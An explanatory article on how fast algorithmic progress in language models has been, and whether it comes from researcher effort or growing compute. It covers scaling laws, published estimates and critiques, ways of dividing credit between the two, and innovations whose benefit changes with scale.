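# Whether algorithmic progress in AI comes from researchers' effort or from growing compute

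## What measured algorithmic progress is

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. For language models, most estimates put this fall at severalfold a year. Researchers disagree about whether the gain comes from their own work on better methods, methods that pay off only because training runs keep growing, the computation that laboratories spend on experiments, or better training data. The answer matters for whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Forecasters express the strength of this feedback loop as a parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran 200,000 simulations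 of the loop and found that the rate of efficiency gains, in both running and training models, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

### Compute, loss and the compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a model's final training run. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Trial runs before the final one count toward a separate quantity, experiment compute.

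The compute first improves a model's ability to predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does so. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. These losses are then averaged over every token in the test text. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, and a probability of 1 adds nothing, so lower is better. Perplexity, another common term in the literature, is the exponential of the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage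 of training. In that stage models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, so estimates of progress based on loss miss whatever developers gained there.

Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula that captures the regularity. The version from which much of this literature starts, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has the form

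L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and the exponents α and β set how steeply. With β at 0.37, for example, doubling the data cuts the last term by about 23%.

Suppose an older method needs 3 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a newer one needs 1. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 relative to the older one, which is called the reference algorithm. A laboratory with a budget of 10 units that adopts the new method can reach the loss for which the old one would have needed 30. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, is therefore 30 units. If a second innovation brings another threefold gain, the combined gain is nine. This arithmetic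 assumes that a gain is the same for large training runs as for small ones, which is not true of every innovation.

Algorithmic progress is the growth of such gains over time. The name is a little misleading, because the term as used in *AI software progress*, a page collecting the research organisation Epoch AI's work on the subject, also covers improvements in data quality and training techniques. Most measurements cannot separate these from improvements in the algorithms themselves.

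### Estimating the rate from past models

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure from historical models because newer models are both larger and better made. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects statistically. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly run tests on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. For 231 of these, they had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the analysis needed.

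Two designs dominate the collection. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual choice for language models in the mid-2010s, reads text one token at a time, summarizing what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Each step depends on the one before it, so training on large amounts of text is slow. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it instead of relying on a running memory. It can process a whole passage in parallel during training, and nearly all of today's large language models are based on it.

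Ho and colleagues modified the scaling law above to account for progress over time. They replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, each of which grows exponentially with the calendar year even when the actual quantity stays the same. A billion parameters in 2020 therefore count for more than a billion in 2015. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 of the 231 models. They fitted the formula to the rest to estimate how much loss falls when N or D grows and how much it falls when a year passes. The ratio of the second effect to the first is the rate at which a year of progress substitutes for physical resources. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

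By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). The study tested around 90 variants of the formula, and pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

The paper's best-known number is a cumulative gain of around 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, or roughly a tripling every year. Ho and colleagues rightly call this extrapolation naive, as they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in the dataset. The figure is also sensitive to small differences in the rate. If the compute required halved every 8.4 months, the gain over nine years would be only about 7,400 times. Over the same period, physical training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold.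 On a logarithmic scale, a little under two-thirds of that growth came from using more compute.

The same data yield a compute-equivalent gain for the Transformer alone of 7.2 times over the other designs in the collection, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. An earlier comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a gain of 61 times, but on a translation task and against a different reference algorithm. A compute-equivalent gain depends on which two methods are compared and on which test.

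### Later estimates, and Whitfill's objection

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do, and individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stop distinguishing between models within a few years, as scores approach full marks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, where the training recipe stays the same, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute each year.

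The calculation's weak point is that k is very uncertain. One generation of LLaMA models gives 4 times a year and another gives 20. Across model families and confidence intervals, estimates range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The calculation also treats k as fixed, so it cannot detect innovations that change how much a laboratory gets from additional compute.

Other researchers pick a level of capability and track how the smallest training run that reaches it shrinks over time. This is simpler, but with few models the estimate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 and came out a month later, with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. Aaron Scher (2025) applied the method to many capability levels and found a median gain of 16 times a year. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker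 (2025) returned to a statistical model and estimated 3 times a year.

Anson Ho, the first author of both papers above, collected these results for Epoch AI in February 2026 and added a revised best guess.

| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated on updated data) |
| Scher (2025) | 16× | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
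| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The 2024 figure of 3 covers only pretraining, while the newer guess of 10 is meant to cover all of training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, so the increase does not mean that progress more than tripled in pace. The newer figure is also a judgement rather than a calculation, and Ho says it might change from day to day. The case for "several times a year" rests mostly on agreement between imperfect methods, plus a few direct comparisons. One compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute but did substantially worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This comparison gives an estimate of 2 to 5 times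 a year.

Agreement between estimation methods is less reassuring if they share a flaw, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that nearly all of them do. In the 2024 model, the quality of algorithms depends only on the calendar year, as if Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good algorithms in 2025. In reality, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and each decides how much to spend on a training run after seeing how well its algorithms perform in smaller experiments. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fitted model will attribute some of the improvement from algorithms to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If those laboratories instead use less data because they are already ahead, the estimate will be too high.

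Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the measured rate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the data exponent β at around 0.37, but the fit to historical models gave about 0.04, which would mean that doubling the data cuts the data term by less than 3%. Because β is in the denominator of the exponential rate of progress, a β nine times too small makes that rate nine times too large. Applied to the whole rate, the correction would reduce progress from 2.7 times a year to about 1.1, leaving very little algorithmic progress to explain.

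Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had already attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. The simulations in Whitfill's note also suggest a smaller bias. With true progress set at 45% a year, the method estimated 93% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Errors of two or three times are serious, but selection could explain the entire ninefold gap only if it were stronger, or the laboratories more unequal, than in those simulations. Ho nonetheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", and it is a good reason to treat every rate in the table as provisional. As a remedy, Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher, rather than the laboratory, decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

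### What the residual contains

In all of these estimates, algorithmic progress is the improvement in models beyond what additional training compute alone should have produced. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. The method gives a residual without identifying what is in it.

The residual includes new architectures, cleaner training text, better-tuned learning rates, and the engineering that keeps large runs from failing halfway. It also includes better ways to divide compute between parameters and data, which Ho and colleagues estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. They say their model cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Some compute also ends up in the residual. If a developer has a large model write training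 text for a small one, the usual accounting covers only the small model's run, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. Software that only keeps the chips busier should not count, because the unit is FLOP, not hours or dollars.

Knowing training compute has become more important as laboratories disclose other data about their models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, though Raschka would have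 preferred training FLOP on that axis. Without knowing the training compute, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much is residual.

Experiments give another reason to ask what makes up the historical residual. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested modern methods against LSTMs in small training runs and measured a total gain of about 7.9 times, compared with 22,000 times in the historical extrapolation. Better data and innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run might each explain part of the difference. Research effort and experiment compute are a different kind of explanation, because they concern how laboratories obtained the better methods and data. These explanations can overlap, since a laboratory may need both an idea and the compute to test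 it.

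## What it means to credit compute or researchers

Growing compute could produce algorithmic progress in three ways, and people who credit compute do not always say which they mean. An existing innovation may yield a larger compute-equivalent gain as training runs grow (amplification). More experiment compute may let researchers find more innovations (discovery). Large budgets may also draw researchers towards methods that make good use of compute (steering).

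These claims are easy to confuse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports amplification when it suggests that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, so a gain that rises with compute also rises steadily over time, even in years when nobody invents anything. The same paper also supports discovery, because an innovation may look modest in a small run but prove transformative in a large one, and limits on compute would make such innovations harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer steering as another explanation of the same results, in which laboratories may have developed methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up.

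Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. To take amplification as an example, suppose a researcher finds a better architecture with a few small experiments, and its gain is 10 times in small training runs and 100 times in large ones. If laboratories then do nothing except train bigger models with it, the measured gain grows tenfold, even though extra experiment compute played no part and the researcher was never thinking about large training runs.

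For discovery, suppose instead that every useful innovation halves the compute needed at any scale, but only one idea in fifty works and each takes a trial run to check. Researchers test ideas in the order they think of them. A laboratory with enough compute for 100 trials a year finds two innovations, for a combined fourfold gain. With 200 trials it finds four, for a sixteenfold gain. Larger training runs don't make its earlier innovations more valuable.

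Steering can happen without either of these effects. Suppose a team can work on halving either training compute or the cost of hand-labelled data. If a training run costs $1 million, halving its compute saves $500,000, and the team may do better to work on data. At $1 billion, the saving is $500 million, so the team switches to compute. The method it finds halves compute at either scale, and the team might work it out on paper, without extra experiments. The larger budget has still sped up algorithmic progress, because it led the team to look for the method.

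In practice the effects may reinforce one another. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that an innovation whose advantage widens with scale is easier to notice in a large experiment, because it beats a carefully tuned older method by a bigger margin there. But Tom Davidson argues that more compute may not always help discovery, because the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and that amount has grown too. A laboratory with 300 units of compute can run three experiments of 100 units. If its compute and the compute each experiment needs both grow tenfold, it can still run only three.

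### Freezing one input

Crediting compute or researchers with a gain is a claim about what would have happened without them, so there are two counterfactuals to consider. In the first, compute stops growing, both for experiments and for final training runs, while researchers keep working. In the second, research stops while laboratories keep scaling up their existing methods. Models would improve in the second case regardless of what drives algorithmic progress, because larger training runs reach lower loss. The useful measure is therefore the compute-equivalent gain over an old reference algorithm. The table shows what would happen to this gain if only compute or only researchers deserved the credit.

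| If the only effect is | Compute frozen, research continues | Research frozen, scaling continues |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | New innovations keep arriving, but the gains from old ones stop growing | The gain keeps rising without any new ideas |
| Discovery | Researchers find only what a fixed supply of experiments allows | The gain stays flat, because nobody is using the extra experiments |
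| Steering | Progress slows, then may recover as researchers turn to methods suited to a fixed budget | The gain stays flat, because nobody is there to change direction |

Freezing research therefore isolates amplification, the only one of the three under which the gain would keep rising. Freezing compute separates the claims less cleanly, because progress could slow under all of them, and much depends on whether it recovers. Cunningham and colleagues ask why researchers don't already know which architectures would lead to superintelligence and lack only the compute to run them. One answer is that nobody has an incentive to look for methods that are too expensive to use, or the means to validate them. By the same reasoning, researchers who faced a lasting limit on compute might learn to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Under the discovery claim,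 the slowdown would be harder to reverse, because additional researchers would have to share the same experiments. They could overcome it only by designing better experiments or needing fewer of them.

Both counterfactuals resemble proposed policies. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought replies that if most past gains depended on scale, the threefold figure is too high for a world with a cap, and the case for restricting research is weaker. A plan called AI 2040 would instead raise training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because good methods are easier to notice at larger scale. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer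 by 2026, even a badly built one would easily outperform an LSTM at that year's scale.

Nobody has run either freeze experiment on the whole field of language modelling. Historical records are a poor substitute because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, they don't show how well a GPT-4 ten times larger would have done with the techniques of its day. Ho and colleagues describe a closer equivalent from another part of computer science, a "time leap challenge" for SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that software and hardware had contributed about equally.

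Forethought reports a similar comparison for language models, based on the projections in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The compute-equivalent gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400 times with compute growing as it did, but only 155 times with every training run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, the Transformer accounts for almost all of the gain, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

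These comparisons do not remove the help that growing compute gave researchers in developing the algorithms. The programmers who wrote the 2019 solvers had twenty years of improving hardware to test them on, and running the solvers on an old machine does not undo that. Similarly, the figure of 155 measures what the innovations that researchers actually found are worth in small runs, which removes only amplification. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers might have found fewer innovations, or different ones that work better at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the true gain could have been below 155 or above it.

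### Dividing the credit

Even someone who knew the outcome of both freezes might be unable to say what share of a past gain came from each cause. One reason is that the shares can depend on the order of the innovations. Suppose two innovations each give a tenfold gain, for a total gain of 100 times. The first adds 9 by going from 1 to 10, and the second adds 90 by going from 10 to 100, so whichever comes second seems ten times as important. Counting in powers of ten removes this problem, because each innovation then contributes one of the two powers of ten in either order.

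Counting in powers of ten does not settle the credit when one cause changes the effect of the other. For example, an innovation might give a 10-fold gain at the old scale of training and a 100-fold gain at a new, larger scale. Scaling alone gives no gain, because gains are measured against the old method at the same scale. The total gain is 100-fold, or two powers of ten. If the innovation is counted first, it contributes one and scaling contributes the other. If scaling is counted first, it contributes none and the innovation contributes both. One of the two powers of ten requires both changes, and it is credited to whichever change is counted second. Researchers therefore deserve either half the credit or all of it, depending on the order, and neither order is wrong.

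The usual compromise is the Shapley average, from cooperative game theory. It averages how much each cause adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. Here researchers get 1 in one order and 2 in the other, so their share is 1.5 and compute's is 0.5. With two causes, this splits the joint part equally. *The Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, a technical appendix on a version of the method, gives the general reason for averaging, which is that when an outcome is a nonlinear function of its causes, the order of removing them usually matters.

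Forethought's figures are close to this example. A gain of 155 times is 2.2 powers of ten and 21,400 times is 4.3, so innovations account for 2.2 or 4.3 powers depending on the order. The Shapley average is about 3.3, or three-quarters of the total. Someone who wanted to stress compute could use the same projections to say that half the progress would not have happened without scaling.

Ho and colleagues divided credit between algorithms and compute using the Shapley average, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They split the predicted improvement in perplexity between pairs of models into four parts: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, scaling up parameters and data received 81% of the credit, and using them better received 19%. Between a 2018 Transformer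 and GPT-2, released a year later, scaling received 95%. Across all the pairs they compared, compute scaling received roughly 60 to 95% and algorithms 5 to 40%. By contrast, when Erdil and Besiroglu compared two image classifiers, AlexNet (2012) and the later ResNeXt-101, they attributed 71% of the improvement to algorithms and 29% to compute.

These percentages are not comparable to the 1.5 and 0.5 of the worked example. Ho and colleagues divided the whole improvement in perplexity, including what larger runs would have brought with unchanged methods, whereas the example divides only the compute-equivalent gain. Their main formula also assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, so it cannot represent amplification. If some gains did grow with scale, the fit would have counted them as effects of either time or model size. Versions of the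 formula in which the scaling exponents change over time predicted held-out models nearly as well.

### What a past share cannot predict

A share of credit accounts for a gain that has already happened, while the feedback parameter r describes what more research effort would bring if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the value of r determines whether the loop in which AI systems improve AI software reinforces itself (r above 1) or dies out (r below 1).

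Suppose cumulative research effort grew tenfold during the 100-fold gain in the worked example. If researchers get all the credit, software efficiency rose by two powers of ten for one power of ten of effort, so r is 2. The Shapley average gives an r of 1.5. If compute had stayed at its old level, the same effort would have produced only a 10-fold gain, and r would have been 1. Scaling compute without researchers would have produced no gain. The Shapley average divides credit for the past gain fairly, but it doesn't match what would have happened if either input had been frozen.

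Even an r of 1 describes only past research, done at the old scale on innovations already found. The next tenfold increase in effort would start from today's larger training runs. At that scale, a new method might bring a 100-fold gain, or the good ideas might have run out, and the historical share would be the same in either case.

Cunningham and colleagues give a pair of formulas that shows how little the past may settle. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T training compute and C the capability of the resulting model. The conventional assumption is

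C = A × T

so that better algorithms help by the same factor at any scale. As an extreme alternative they consider

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Algorithms now help only until they reach the limit of what the available compute can exploit. As long as A stays below T, the two formulas give identical results, so no record from such a period could tell them apart. Now freeze T at 100 and let researchers raise A from 100 to 1,000. Under the conventional formula capability rises from 10,000 to 100,000, and under the alternative it stays at 10,000.

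Forecasts still have to start from the historical record. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates progress with compute held constant, including compute for experiments, and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software. If part of that half came from growing compute amplifying software gains, that part would end when compute stopped growing. Epoch AI considers this a general weakness in models of the feedback loop. These models treat software progress as the result of research effort, alone or combined with experiment compute, and leave out the growth of training runs, so they may greatly overstate what research effort achieves.

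Forecasts require an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. To estimate it inside AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The third question is needed because doubling both may achieve more than the separate doublings would suggest, which is also why the worked example has no single answer. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, though, and Ho and Whitfill would rather assign compute budgets to researchers at random and measure how much each group discovers. This would test discovery directly, but finding out whether the resulting innovations still work at the largest scales would require a training run of that size.

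## Innovations whose benefit grows with scale

An innovation is scale-invariant if its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every level of training compute, and scale-dependent if the gain changes with compute. If a scale-invariant method halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP, it also halves it at 10²⁵, so one test at any scale measures its gain. A scale-dependent method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2 at the lower level and 1,000 at the higher one. Because the gain can vary, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

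### Deriving the gain function

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor E. Suppose the reducible loss of each method falls as a power of compute, and that both methods have the same floor:

old method: a·C^(−α)

new method: b·C^(−β)

To find the gain, let the old method spend C and ask what compute C′ the new one needs for the same loss. Setting a·C^(−α) equal to b·C′^(−β) and solving gives

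C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The gain is C divided by C′, so

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

The gain is constant if the exponents match, because the power of C is then zero, and it grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent. With α = 0.06 and β = 0.09, for example, the power is 1 − 0.06/0.09, or one-third, so a thousandfold rise in compute raises the gain tenfold. A method with a fivefold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have a fiftyfold gain at 10²¹ FLOP, even if nobody had changed the method in between.

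In this formula, C is the compute used by the old method. Laboratories that have already switched know how much compute they use with the new method, and the gain rises as that amount to the power β/α − 1. In the example this exponent is one-half, so a thousandfold rise in the laboratory's own compute multiplies the gain by about 32. This figure and the one based on the old method's compute describe the same pair of curves, but a reader comparing published growth rates needs to know which method's compute is growing.

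The two curves cross at a compute level C*, where the gain is 1, so the gain at compute C is (C/C*)^(1−α/β). Below C*, the steeper method is worse than the one it eventually replaces.

### Progress relative to what

When every innovation is scale-invariant, the choice of reference algorithm doesn't affect the measured rate of progress. If method B is always five times as efficient as method A, then each later model's gain over A is five times its gain over B, and both gains grow at the same rate. But if B's lead over A widens with compute, gains measured against A grow faster than gains measured against B.

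*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. The gain from the same series of models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 times when measured against dense Transformers.

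Neither percentage is firm. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, the exponents in the paper imply about 48% when that figure describes the LSTM's compute and about 73% when it describes the Transformer's. The 0% follows from an assumption in earlier literature that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. Forethought disputes this, citing work in which the advantage grows. One such study, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), trained over 300 models and found that the advantage rises as a power of compute, reaching more than 7 times for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. If that is right, even a dense reference would show some progress. But a reference with the same exponent as the newest models would still show none, so rapid progress measured against LSTMs does not guarantee that methods are improving on those in use today.

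In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the historical estimates. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Suppose also that the field adopts it in 2018, then builds larger models for seven years and changes nothing else. This would still count as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms under the standard method. Byrnes puts this at 50% a year, though tenfold over seven years is about 39% a year.

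The extra progress appears because Ho and colleagues' main formula fits one scaling exponent to the whole period. If including LSTMs lowers that exponent to 0.06 while the exponent for Transformers is 0.09, larger Transformers will perform better than the formula predicts for their size. Larger models also come later, so some of this surplus looks like yearly progress. The amount depends on which models are in the dataset.

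### Scale-dependent is not the same as compute-dependent

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar-sounding distinction. It calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at a baseline level of compute but helps a lot at a higher level, and compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at both.

This leaves out methods that are already useful in small runs and become far more useful in large ones. The Transformer may be one. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent, partly because a study of speech models found LSTMs more efficient at small scale. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in its text experiments that the Transformer was already about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. By those measurements, the Transformer is scale-dependent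 but not compute-dependent, because the crossing point C* of its gain function lies below the scale at which anyone would run an experiment. A compute-dependent method has its crossing point at or above that scale.

The implications of scale dependence vary with how much an innovation helps at small scale. A laboratory with little compute gets no benefit from an innovation that does nothing at that scale. But if the innovation gives an eightfold gain at small scale and a hundredfold gain at the frontier, the small laboratory falls behind but is still much better off than before.

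Sanderson and colleagues tested their categories by training small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps per run. They measured the gain by comparing how many steps the standard and modified models needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Their category | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
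| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods change how tokens use earlier tokens. Sparse attention lets each token use only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares stored information to save memory. Both were harmful in the smaller model and close to break-even in the larger one. This partly fits the category, but neither method showed the large benefit that the definition requires. The figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with the losses in the same table. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the standard model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of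 at least 1. Multi-query attention is also an odd test case, since its main benefit is faster text generation after training.

The result for the compute-independent methods is more surprising. They helped at both model sizes, as predicted, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. That drop makes them scale-dependent too, by the exact definition. The experiment cannot establish a trend, because it tested only two model sizes and trained them for a fixed number of steps, far short of full training. It supports the claim that these methods work at every scale, but not that they work equally well at every scale.

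### A misallocation that costs more as runs grow

A gain can grow with scale even if the network's design stays the same. The main example is how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that parameters and text should grow about equally.

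*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the efficiency gain from replacing Kaplan's recipe with Chinchilla's. It assumes the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and uses it to calculate the loss of a model built to Kaplan's recipe. The gain is about 1.5 times at 10¹⁷ FLOP, falls to almost exactly 1 near 10¹⁹, where the two recipes nearly agree, then rises to 1.8 at 10²¹ and about 7 at 10²³.

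The reason is that the scaling law has separate terms for parameters and data. Under Kaplan's recipe, the parameter term shrinks quickly while the data term hardly moves, so a growing share of the remaining loss comes from too little text. The correction changes how compute is split between parameters and data but leaves their exponents the same. Because the two terms fall at different speeds, loss under Kaplan's recipe does not follow a single power law, and the gain function derived above does not apply across the whole range. It does apply at very large scale, where the data term dominates, Kaplan's recipe behaves like a method with a shallower exponent, and the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute.

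These gains are calculated, and nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's recipe. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

### Gains that shrink

If the new method has the shallower exponent, 1 − α/β is negative and the new method's advantage shrinks as compute grows, until the old method overtakes it. The clearest recent evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. (Forethought cites data filtering as another possible case.) AdamW, the usual choice, scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole adjustment together. Their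 developers have often claimed that these optimizers cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the alternatives' claimed advantage came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, made training with a widely copied AdamW recipe twice as fast on a small model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best matrix-based optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of these matrix-based optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. With model size fixed, however, the gain rose with the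 amount of training text, so whether it grows or shrinks depends on what is scaled up.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that optimizers using only the sign of each adjustment could beat AdamW with large enough batches of text, but that they lost this lead in larger models.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, also blame tuning, this time of the new optimizers. The best learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) change as a model gets wider, and the right adjustment differs between optimizers. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted both settings by rules derived for each optimizer, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when they left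 the settings alone. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW reduced its gain to less than 1.1 times at the largest size, about the same as Wen and colleagues had found.

This explanation of the earlier result is plausible but not proven. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, but only up to about half a billion parameters. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models they extrapolated the settings, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. If the extrapolated settings for Muon were slightly off, its gain would have seemed to shrink. Even a small effect on loss would matter because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the exponent relating loss to compute can be as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of around 40% in compute.

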